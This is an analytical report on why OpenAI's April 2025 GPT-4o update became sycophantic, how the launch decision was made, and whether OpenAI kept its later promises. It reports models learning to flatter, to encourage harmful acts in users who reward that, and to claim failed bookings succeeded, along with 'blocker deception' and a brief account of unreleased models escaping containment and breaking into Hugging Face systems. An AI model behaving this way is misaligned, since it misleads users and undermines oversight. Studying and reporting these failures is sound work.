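
### Warnings before April 2025

Researchers had described the basic risk well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, looked for the source of that risk in the data that companies use to train reward models. The team took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature influenced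 people's choices.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though not always the best. The effect was small, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. People also rewarded truthfulness. The relative weighting of signals matters most when a mild bias like this exists alongside a preference for the truth.

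Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its Claude 2 chatbot. They collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that agreed with them. The reward model scored these answers above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were independent crowdworkers who did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so users judging answers to their own questions might well do worse.

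Optimizing against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling reduced two of the forms the team measured, while reinforcement learning increased some forms. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed to it. Shapira and colleagues' condition helps explain these results, because whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on which answers the starting model gives and how the reward ranks them.

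The second warning was directly about thumbs ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. The simulated users discussed their problems in a kind of therapy, tried to book something, asked whether to do something harmful, or asked political questions.

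The model had already gone through safety training, and at first it behaved well in almost all cases. Within a few rounds it had learned to encourage drug use or violence in the therapy conversations if the user wanted encouragement. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and it agreed strongly with extreme views in political conversations. The experiment shows how quickly a safety-trained model can learn to give such replies if users reward them. It doesn't show how often real people would, because the designers set up the simulated users to do so.

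Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded harmful validation. Even when it was only 2%, the model learned to recognize those users from details in their background and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard sycophancy tests showed no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to help in the therapy conversations. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking instead.

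The April update, by contrast, flattered almost everyone, including journalists and professional skeptics, so OpenAI found out within days. A model that flattered only the most receptive users could have stayed in use much longer.

### How much do people prefer agreement, and what does memory add?

The most recent evidence complicates the idea that human feedback teaches flattery in general. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement is often the right response, since users are often right. They graded how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human choices, and separately judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's dataset, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from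 Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena) and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable.

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was justified, such as with correct factual claims. For mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, people favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but slightly favored the less validating one in Community Alignment. This is consistent with the conjecture that users judging their own conversations are the most biased raters, but the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the comparison isn't a clean test. The Chatbot Arena figure is still a concern for OpenAI because the site's voters are the closest of the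 three groups to ChatGPT's users. Mistaken claims about relationships also resemble the conversations in which the April model told people that all their negative thoughts were correct.

The same researchers found that a model can become more sycophantic without being trained on clicks. They had a language model grade answers against written rubrics for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained a small model on the grades. They deliberately selected 20 qualities likely to cause trouble. The rubric for supportiveness, for instance, rewarded answers that validated the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasize these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference is modest, and rubrics for randomly chosen qualities had effects in both directions. Still, a company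 could stop using thumbs data and accidentally reward flattery through its own description of a supportive assistant.

Memory acts after training, by changing what the model reads before it answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user, followed by a message designed to invite undeserved agreement. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model in the April update. A profile of somebody else had almost no effect. The user's own profile had a weaker effect when a long conversation separated it from the question.

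OpenAI had said only that memory made things worse in some cases. The later result suggests a broader effect, but the profiles were synthetic, the messages were chosen to provoke agreement, and the effect was strongest when the profile was placed directly before the question. Real memories may be sparse or irrelevant. Memory can plausibly worsen a model's existing tendency to agree by giving it information about what to agree with. It is less likely to explain why so many users noticed a change in the same weekend, since the model also flattered people it had no memories of and people testing it with absurd prompts.

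### Was the user signal really new?

According to OpenAI, the April update introduced the thumbs reward, but the Wall Street Journal describes a longer history. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) wrote that an internal shift from evaluations by professionals toward one-click user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Low (2025) reposted a longer text of the article, in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, which describes how the shift came about.

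According to people involved in the training, GPT-4o learned from users' choices between two answers shown side by side. ChatGPT showed these comparisons millions of times a day. OpenAI internally called the approach LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". One person who worked on GPT-4o described it as training a model to have the same preferences as the users, after which "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

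OpenAI was already training models heavily on user signals before it released GPT-4o in May 2024. Versions trained this way showed little improvement on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI put one on LM Arena anonymously, people liked it far more than expected, so engineers kept relying on user signals in later updates. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

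The two accounts could both be true. A choice between two answers is a different kind of data from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, and OpenAI called the thumbs reward "additional", so it may already have been using other user signals. GPT-4o could have learned from paired choices for a year before OpenAI added thumbs in April 2025. That long reliance on paired choices might explain why GPT-4o already showed signs of sycophancy in March, before the thumbs reward could have had any effect, and the April changes might explain why the sycophancy suddenly became much worse.

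In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as one of the signals it used to teach its models in general, and did not suggest that they were new. Perhaps the company had previously used them in a weaker way, such as selecting training examples as Meta did, and made them a separate reward only in April, but this is a guess. OpenAI also has not said what its "primary reward signal" was. Its claim that this signal restrained sycophancy makes sense if the signal came mainly from professional raters or written policy, but would be strange if the signal was itself trained on users' paired choices.

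The omission of LUPO from the May account matters even if everything in it is true, because a reader would conclude that the trouble began with one new ingredient in one update and that the rollback removed it. According to the Journal, users' preferences had been central to GPT-4o's success from the beginning, and the version OpenAI restored had probably learned from them too. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence on future models, but it did not say how large the adjustment was.

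OpenAI has not published the figures that could settle the dispute, such as the weights on its reward signals before and after the update or how much sycophancy each change added. The most useful evidence would be an ablation, an experiment that repeats the training with one ingredient left out. The company may already have had much of what it needed for one, since its engineers test changes separately before combining them. They could have run the same flattering and critical prompts on each separate version and on the final model. If the version with only the thumbs reward was already much more sycophantic, that reward was the main cause. If each version looked almost normal and only the combination was sycophantic, OpenAI's "early assessment" was right.

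## Why was the update launched when testers said it felt off?

Whichever training change did most to make the model flatter people, OpenAI had a chance to stop the update, known internally as HH, before release. OpenAI published its account of the decision on 2 May 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries published an investigation in The New York Times that November, after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. In both accounts, test users liked the update, some expert testers had doubts, and OpenAI released it anyway. The accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem, which matters a good deal for judging the decision.

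### How HH won

After engineers narrowed the candidates to a handful, OpenAI A/B tested them with some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. When OpenAI explained the decision, it wrote that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but it did not mention return rates.

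Nobody has published the size of HH's lead, the number of users in the test or how long it ran. Nie and colleagues at Meta did disclose that their A/B tests of character chatbots ran for seven days each, and that the best result was a 19.4% rise in engagement depth. A similar figure for HH would show how much OpenAI stood to lose by delaying the launch.

The result was probably accurate within its limits. In *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), a July episode of OpenAI's podcast, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that only a small fraction of its power users had flagged the sycophancy and that not many ordinary users had noticed it. Chen had reason to play down the problem, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries also write that the users who hated HH were OpenAI's most vocal ones, and a small trial could easily have missed them.

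It is less clear that people liked HH because it flattered them. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants used a chatbot without knowing its model or instructions, then said whether they would want the same one for a future task. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual did not increase demand for it. Participants did ask for the newer GPT-5.2 more often than GPT-4o, by 5.6 percentage points, so people can prefer a new model for reasons other than extra flattery. HH had other attractions too, since engineers had been working on its science, coding, intuition and memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is localized and varies with the subject and with how open the user is, so an average over everyone who tried HH could hide a strong preference among a few of them.

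An A/B test can't separate these explanations, because users judge each version as a whole. HH could have won because users loved the praise, or because they loved the better code and put up with the praise. Choosing the most popular finalist may also have made the flattery slightly worse. If the finalists differed in how much they flattered, and users liked flattery even a little, the winner would tend to be one of the more flattering ones.

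### What the testers said

HH did less well in the vibe check. The Model Behavior team said it felt off, according to one member. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and that its validation of users was wildly exaggerated. They also report that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI had given a milder description six months before their account.

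| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' reaction | The few who tried the model seemed to like it | They preferred HH's responses and returned daily more often (four employees) |
| Testers' reaction | Some said the behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style | Model Behavior said HH felt off (one member of the team) |
| Sycophancy | Nobody explicitly flagged it in hands-on testing, though staff had discussed the risk for a while | Model Behavior opened a Slack channel about it (three employees) |
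| Reason for launch | Positive signals from users | Performance metrics beat the vibe check (no source given) |

OpenAI wrote its account within about a week of the release and could consult every message and test result. But it quoted none of them, and it had an obvious interest in making a warning it had overridden sound weak. Hill and Valentino-DeVries relied on people's recollections, some of them anonymous, and published seven months after the launch. By then everyone knew that HH had been sycophantic, so people who had felt only a vague unease could easily remember having identified the problem.

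Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's denial is narrow. The company said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy "as part of our internal hands-on testing", and a conversation on Slack may not count as part of testing. The Slack channel might be one of the discussions OpenAI says its staff had been having for a while. Over-the-top validation is also a matter of tone and style, so a tester's complaint that the tone was too much could appear in one account as a concern about style and in the other as evidence that the tester had spotted sycophancy.

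Still, Model Behavior probably felt more than a vague unease. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* reports that some of the team's members had talked to The Verge in February 2025 about ridding ChatGPT of "empty praise" and of its tendency to be a "people pleaser", so they could describe the fault two months before HH displayed it. The most likely explanation, though this is a guess, is that the testers recognized the problem and discussed it among themselves, while the people deciding on the launch heard something weaker, closer to "it feels off". The date of the Slack channel and a list of its members would help a lot in confirming or refuting this.

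The order of events is also uncertain. OpenAI's general description of its process lists the vibe check before the A/B test, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries put it afterwards, as the last check before full release. Experts may have kept talking to the model throughout. But if they gave their main verdict last, they were objecting to a model that users had already preferred in the A/B test, which is harder than keeping a model they doubted out of the test.

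### Who made the decision?

It is unclear who gave the final approval. OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch the model". Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes", but name no decision-maker either. Nick Turley was overseeing the update, Sam Altman announced the release, and Joanne Jang headed Model Behavior, the team that had doubts. It is also unclear whether Model Behavior asked for a delay or only reported its impression, and whether Altman knew of the warning when he praised the new personality.

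In July 2025, Georgetown Law's open questions included what the approval process was, who was accountable for authorizing the release, and how well a model had to perform to be deployed. Prosecutors may learn more than reporters have. In June 2026, the New York attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a multistate investigation that covers ChatGPT's sycophantic behavior among many other issues, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

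### Why launching was the easier choice

OpenAI described the choice as whether to withhold the update, despite good evaluations and A/B results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Under this framing, release is the default and the testers have to justify a delay. With the same facts, OpenAI could have asked whether to launch the update based only on evidence that users liked it, despite the doubts of the people who knew the Model Spec best. The burden of proof would then have fallen on the people who wanted to launch.

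The testers had little evidence to meet that burden. The A/B test produced figures that managers could compare across candidates, while the testers had only an impression that the model felt "slightly off". A bad score on a sycophancy test would have quantified that impression, but OpenAI's deployment process didn't include such a test. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process.

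OpenAI could have started from the sycophancy evaluation that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed in 2022. Some AI experts told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they were astounded OpenAI didn't already have such an evaluation. Anthropic's test questions are public, and Georgetown Law links to them. But they might not have caught HH, because they mainly check whether a model adopts opinions that the user has stated, for instance on politics or philosophy, while HH's most conspicuous faults were praise and emotional validation. OpenAI's existing offline tests of behavior had "generally looked good", so a poorly matched sycophancy test might have looked good too and made the launch even easier.

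The testers also had no power to block a release. A manager who agreed with Model Behavior could have held HH back, but would also have had to give up or postpone its gains in science and coding, because the update was a single model.

OpenAI's general attitude to releases also favored launching. In the July podcast, Chen said that nothing replaces letting models have "contact with the world", and that if the company needs to revert something, "that's fine". Turley added that frequent updates lower the stakes of each one. In *Nick Turley*, an August 2025 episode of the product management show Lenny's Podcast, he said he used to ask colleagues whether a project was "maximally accelerated" so often that someone turned the question into a Slack emoji. He made an exception for the safety of frontier models, which he said needs a rigorous process with outside testing. OpenAI seems to have treated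 a change to GPT-4o's personality as ordinary product development, where Turley wanted speed. Both interviews took place after the rollback, so they can't show what anyone was thinking in April, but they suggest that the episode had not made either man more cautious about releasing quickly.

### How much should the warning have counted?

An example with invented numbers helps to show how informative the A/B tests and the testers' warnings were. In this example, 100 of 1,000 candidate models are badly sycophantic. Users often like flattery, so 80% of the sycophantic candidates do well in an A/B test, compared with 60% of the others. Testers flag 50% of the sycophantic candidates and 10% of the others.

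| Candidates | Badly sycophantic | Not badly sycophantic | Chance of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| With a good A/B result | 80 | 540 | 13% |
| With a good A/B result and a tester warning | 40 | 54 | 43% |

The same calculation in odds shows how much each piece of evidence contributes:

odds of sycophancy = (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × (0.8 ÷ 0.6) × (0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.74

Odds of 0.74 to 1 are a chance of about 43%. The second factor, for the A/B test, is 1.33, which is greater than 1, so the good result is a slight reason for suspicion. An A/B test in which flattery improves the result cannot show that a model doesn't flatter, however many users take part, because a larger trial only measures more precisely how much they like it. The warning multiplies the odds by 5.

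The good A/B result would be reassuring if sycophantic models did worse with users than other models. The findings in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* make that conceivable. If only 30% of sycophantic candidates did well, the chance that the model was sycophantic, given both the testers' warning and the A/B result, would fall to 22%. That is still more than double the starting figure, because the warning raises the chance more than the A/B result lowers it.

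The result depends heavily on how often testers complain about models that turn out fine. If they warned about 40% of those, the chance in the original example would be only 16%, and managers could reasonably dismiss one more complaint. OpenAI has never published the testers' record. The calculation also assumes that, for a given kind of model, users' and testers' reactions are independent. But some harmless models may be unusually warm, which could please users and worry testers. If testers warned about 15% of the harmless models that users liked, instead of 10%, the chance would be 33%.

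A test for sycophancy would have helped more than arguing about these figures. Suppose the test flags 80% of sycophantic models and 10% of the others. For a candidate that had already pleased users and worried testers, failing the test would raise the chance that it was sycophantic from 43% to 86%, and passing would lower it to 14%.

Even a correct probability doesn't tell a manager whether to launch. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a rule for that from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing a bad model divided by the cost of delaying a good one unnecessarily. The release is justified only if:

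odds that the model is bad ≤ 1 ÷ L

With odds of 0.74, launching makes sense only if L is at most 1.35. A manager would launch if they thought a bad release was only slightly worse than a needless delay, but would wait if they thought it was twice as bad. If the company believes it can always revert a model easily, L is low. That belief was partly right in April, as OpenAI withdrew HH within days. But hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week, and a rollback cannot undo the effects of advice already followed.

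### Measurement error or value decision?

As far as anyone has reported, nobody at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, and the Model Spec told models not to flatter. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, makes the plainest case for a measurement error in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* He writes that the company had not run the right tests and so did not know that the model was disobeying its goals. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's main conclusion afterwards was that it urgently needed sycophancy tests, which were already in development. If one had been ready and the update had failed it badly, OpenAI would very likely have held the update back.

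OpenAI also had a reason to trust users over insiders. In the July podcast, Chen recalled the night before ChatGPT's release in 2022, when Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, asked the model ten tough questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. OpenAI launched anyway, and ChatGPT became one of the fastest-growing products in history. Chen concluded that people who build models get used to their abilities so quickly that they can't see them as an outsider would. Turley took that night's argument as a reminder of "how wrong we all are when it comes to AI". Managers who remember that launch may discount an expert's bad feeling in good faith, because they think users' reactions are better evidence.

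But users were the better evidence in 2022 because the question was whether people would find the model useful. Their approval can't show whether a model follows a rule against pleasing people at the expense of the truth. Adler himself pointed to the conflict with the written policy during the episode, when he told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had "an entire section" against sycophancy. OpenAI's managers already knew that people who had internalized the document had reservations about HH and that users liked the model, and they went with the users. Simon Willison (2025) drew the same conclusion on the day OpenAI published its account, writing that the biggest miss was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

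This is the case for calling the launch a value decision, even if nobody chose flattery. If users' liking outranks expert judgment of the policy whenever the two conflict, that ranking determines the model's purpose, including in cases no one foresaw. At Meta, Nie and colleagues openly define their goal as increasing engagement, so when they release the version that engages people most, they are doing what they said they would. OpenAI had published a different goal, but for this launch, and within the limits of its safety tests, it acted as though its goal were closer to Meta's.

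Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the idea to work by Rudner and Douglas, applies it to tests of machine learning models, and observes that weighing the possible errors against each other inevitably involves value judgments. In April 2025 the claim was that HH was good enough to release. OpenAI could wrongly accept it and expose people to a sycophantic model, or wrongly reject it and delay a better model by a few weeks. OpenAI could not determine from the evidence alone how much of the first risk was worth taking to avoid the second.

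A single launch doesn't establish a rule, and OpenAI has never said that A/B results take precedence over the Model Spec. But its choice of fallback shows that it was willing to give up some compliance with the rule against sycophancy even when it knew about the problem. OpenAI restored GG, an earlier version, for its technical gains, although Altman had called that version too sycophantic as well, so a missing test can't explain the choice. This doesn't prove that engagement ranked first, because OpenAI was acting in an emergency and accepted flattery in exchange for ability, not popularity.

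On balance, measurement error explains why OpenAI did not know how sycophantic HH was, but not why the company launched it while its own testers had doubts. A sycophancy test would have made such doubts rarer and easier to resolve, but someone would still have had to decide what score should block the release of a popular model. HH might have narrowly failed the test even though users clearly preferred it, leaving the same managers with much the same choice.

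## Did OpenAI make the changes it promised?

On 29 April 2025 OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a second post three days later, it admitted that it had also been wrong to launch the update. Critics mostly welcomed the second post. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had criticized the company over the episode, was glad it had shared more. Steven Adler appreciated OpenAI plainly admitting that it had no deployment tests for sycophancy, and hoped it would now write a test for every goal in the Model Spec.

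John Pressman, who writes about language models, argued that OpenAI's post gave too little detail to tell an ordinary deployment mistake from something much worse. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* (2025), thought OpenAI was presenting itself as a victim of its own success, while critics suspected carelessness.

The two posts contain eight commitments that outsiders can at least try to check.

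| Commitment | Made on | Public record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before deployment | 2 May | Kept for GPT-5, hard to verify since |
| Treat behavior problems as launch-blocking, even when A/B tests look good | 2 May | Can't be verified |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | 2 May | Can't be verified |
| Weight feedback toward long-term satisfaction | 29 April | Can't be verified |
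| Add an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | 2 May | Partly kept, at most |
| Offer a choice of default personalities | 29 April | Kept |
| Seek democratic input on default behavior | 29 April | Partly kept |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | 2 May | Largely kept |

### The sycophancy scores

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores on 7 August 2025, 100 days after the first post, when it released GPT-5. The scores are in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public report on the model's safety tests. OpenAI had adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use, but for GPT-5 it changed the training. It had the model respond to conversations resembling real ones, scored each response for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal.

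For the offline test, OpenAI used messages that resembled real use and could provoke a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast version of GPT-5, which answers most questions in ChatGPT, scored 0.052 (64% lower), and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040 (72% lower). OpenAI did not explain the scale, so a reader can't tell whether 0.052 means that about one answer in twenty was sycophantic or that many answers were slightly sycophantic.

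OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of the fast version by grading a random sample of its responses to real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The April trial did not measure sycophancy this way. When a trial does, managers can see whether a popular candidate is also sycophantic.

The percentages are only relative, though. A 69% reduction would leave about 3% of GPT-4o's answers sycophantic if 10% had been before, or about 0.3% if 1% had been. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. The baseline was also the latest GPT-4o rather than HH, the update OpenAI had withdrawn. HH has no public score, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much worse it was than the version OpenAI restored, or whether the new test would have caught it.

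OpenAI used a sycophancy score in training, which raises a more serious doubt. If the same automatic grader scored the training and test responses, GPT-5 may have learned partly to avoid what that grader detects, and the score would then exaggerate the improvement. The online result comes from real conversations and is of a similar size, so it's unlikely that the model merely learned to handle the test prompts. But if OpenAI used a similar grader for both results, it could have missed the same kinds of sycophancy in each. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether or how the graders differed.

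Adler had worried in April that a model might learn to avoid only the obvious kind of flattery. Zvi Mowshowitz had a similar concern about GPT-5. In *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), he thought the fast version was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality and its reduced sycophancy, which "still isn't great". Elsewhere in the series, he called subtler flattery a large short-term improvement because the old kind was so obnoxious. He did not expect training against one misbehavior at a time to work in the long term, since people may stop noticing the misbehavior.

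Shortly before the card appeared, Georgetown Law had complained that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The card partly addresses this complaint by giving a method and a result. An outsider would still need the test messages and grading instructions to repeat the measurement. A score on a public sycophancy dataset would have been easier for others to check.

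### What happened to the scores after GPT-5

Several later OpenAI system cards have no section on sycophancy, including *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025), *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), which covers the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. "Instant" is OpenAI's name for the fast models that handle everyday chats, so flattery matters most in these releases.

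OpenAI continued to measure behavior. In October 2025 it reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the share of unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. By November its pre-launch safety review included tests for conversations in which a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and for emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to or dependence on ChatGPT.

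These tests probably do more to prevent serious harm than a general sycophancy score. A model that congratulates someone for leaving their family over radio signals in the walls should fail the delusion test. But a model could pass both tests and still call every ordinary outline a game-changer, and such flattery was the more common complaint in April. OpenAI may well run its sycophancy test on every new model without publishing the result, so outsiders can't tell whether it has dropped the test.

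OpenAI's most recent system cards focus more on whether models are honest about their work. The contents list of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, has headings for deception in coding and for broken search tools, but none for sycophancy in its sections on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model fails to mention an obstacle that stopped it from doing its job. This focus makes sense for models that increasingly carry out long tasks alone. A model that hides a failed step and one that hides a poor opinion of a manuscript both leave the user with too good an impression of the work, but a test for the first would not necessarily detect the second.

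OpenAI already has a method it could use to estimate sycophancy regularly. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labeled the new answers automatically. It then estimated how often the model would break various rules in normal use, including a rate of 0.056% of the model's turns for harassment. OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns of significant biases, but it also applied it to deception. If OpenAI added a label for undeserved praise, it could estimate before launch how often a new model would flatter ordinary users.

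### What outsiders found

Adler ran his own tests soon after the rollback and found that ChatGPT's behavior was still strange. In some tests, the model had apparently overcorrected and tended to disagree with whatever the user said. He had no access to the underlying system, so the cause is uncertain, though OpenAI's new instruction against flattery is an obvious possibility.

His result matters for how sycophancy should be tested. A model that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score on a test that counts only undeserved agreement. A better test asks the same question several times and changes only the user's stated opinion. For example, a tester could submit the same chapter twice, saying once that they love it and once that they hate it, and compare the critiques. A model that follows the Model Spec may adjust its tone, but its judgment should stay roughly the same. That judgment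 would move toward the user's opinion if the model were sycophantic and away from it if the model were contrarian. A single score like the one in the GPT-5 card doesn't show whether a model has become more accurate or just more disagreeable.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic tested some of each other's models. Anthropic concluded that all the models it studied from both companies, except OpenAI's reasoning model o3, had some trouble with sycophancy. The tests included GPT-4o but not GPT-5, which had not come out yet. The results suggest that OpenAI's problem was not unique, but they don't show whether its retraining worked.

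Later impressions from users conflict. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* contrasts complaints from users who found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever with a journalist's five informal tests, whose results didn't match those complaints. Neither settles the matter, because five prompts are too few and people rarely post about an answer that was suitably restrained.

### Has a behavior problem ever blocked a launch?

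OpenAI's most demanding promise was to block launches over behavior problems on the basis of imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It is not publicly known to have held back a ChatGPT model because of its personality. That is weak evidence that it broke the promise, because companies usually drop failed candidates without announcing it. The models OpenAI released are more informative, since some of their system cards describe tests with conflicting results.

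Three of these cards include what OpenAI calls dynamic tests. In these tests, another program plays a troubled user and adapts to the model's replies as they talk, and a grader checks each of the model's messages against OpenAI's policy. The scores below are the share of messages that complied. The GPT-5.3 Instant scores come from the May 2026 card, which gives figures for that model and its predecessor.

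| New model | Test | Previous model | New model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm | 0.976 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Emotional reliance | 0.995 | 0.963 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

OpenAI considered the May result statistically insignificant, but the August one was significant. In the August test, the share of messages that broke the policy tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. In all three cases OpenAI launched the model and reported that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in its trials with real users.

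The August launch resembles the situation OpenAI had described in its promise, because the company released the model when a proxy measurement looked worse but the online test looked fine. Unlike in April 2025, however, OpenAI checked the online trial for harmful replies as well as for whether users liked the model. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so 9.9% is far above the rate in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better than the May update of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 0.852 on the same test. OpenAI never promised that every decline would stop a launch, and nobody can say whether it broke its own rule until it publishes the minimum score for a release.

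OpenAI saw no increase online, but it warned in its own card for GPT-5.1 that the online figures had wide error bars, because bad responses in sensitive conversations are very rare and A/B tests are fairly small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one response in 10,000 is harmful and OpenAI checks 50,000 responses from each version. The old model would produce about 5 harmful responses, and a new model that was twice as bad would produce about 10. With 15 cases in total, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time even if the two models were equally safe, so a test of this size could easily miss a doubling.

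The offline tests find plenty of failures because OpenAI builds them from hard cases, but it isn't clear how those failures translate into harm. It might be sensible to delay a model when the offline decline is significant and the online trial is too small to rule out a similar one. OpenAI instead launched and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparities between the offline and online results. It made that commitment in almost the same words in March, May and August 2026, but none of the three cards reports what such an investigation found.

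GPT-5.1 is a milder example that is closer to flattery. OpenAI described the Instant version as more conversational than its predecessor. It did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the 3 October version, both offline and in early online measurements, although OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the online result. It still did better than the August version. Small declines are easy to accept when each model is compared only with the one before it, and they can add up. Comparing each model with the best earlier version would make the accumulated decline harder to overlook.

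OpenAI has shown that it can make behavior tests launch-blocking, as it promised in May 2025, when the stakes are high enough. In July 2026 some of its unreleased models escaped a controlled environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Afterwards OpenAI delayed parts of the development of GPT-6 Astra for several weeks and paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards. It also introduced alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before employees could use them widely as coding agents. These tests check whether a model respects security limits, so they don't show that OpenAI has a similar requirement for how a model talks to users.

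There is even less evidence on whether OpenAI kept its related promise to give hands-on testing more weight. In the cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI publishes scores and discusses changes in them, but it doesn't mention what its expert testers thought of the model's tone. A short statement from those testers, including any objections, would take little effort and would show whether anyone had overruled them.

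### Does OpenAI still train on what users like?

Lowe praised the second post, whose main disclosure was the use of thumbs-up data, but he thought using that data at all was risky because "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong". Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, went further and argued that rewards should not come from users at all. He said the damage is limited when a model finds a shortcut to a high score in mathematics, but a model scored on users' reactions can find shortcuts that work by influencing users' minds.

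OpenAI had answered this in its post, where it said that the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and took responsibility for interpreting feedback correctly. It saw the mistake as one of how it had balanced this signal against others. That is reasonable if another reward reliably catches flattery, which the sycophancy score in GPT-5's training was meant to do. It is less convincing if flattery is only one of many things that can go wrong, as Lowe feared, because OpenAI can add a reward to counter a fault only if it already knows about that fault.

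User signals still played some part in the system. GPT-5 had a router that decides which model should answer each question. According to OpenAI, the router was continuously trained on measured correctness, which responses users preferred and when users switched models. The router doesn't write text, so it can't learn to flatter users itself, but it could learn to send them to whichever model they like best. A more agreeable model would then get more of the conversations.

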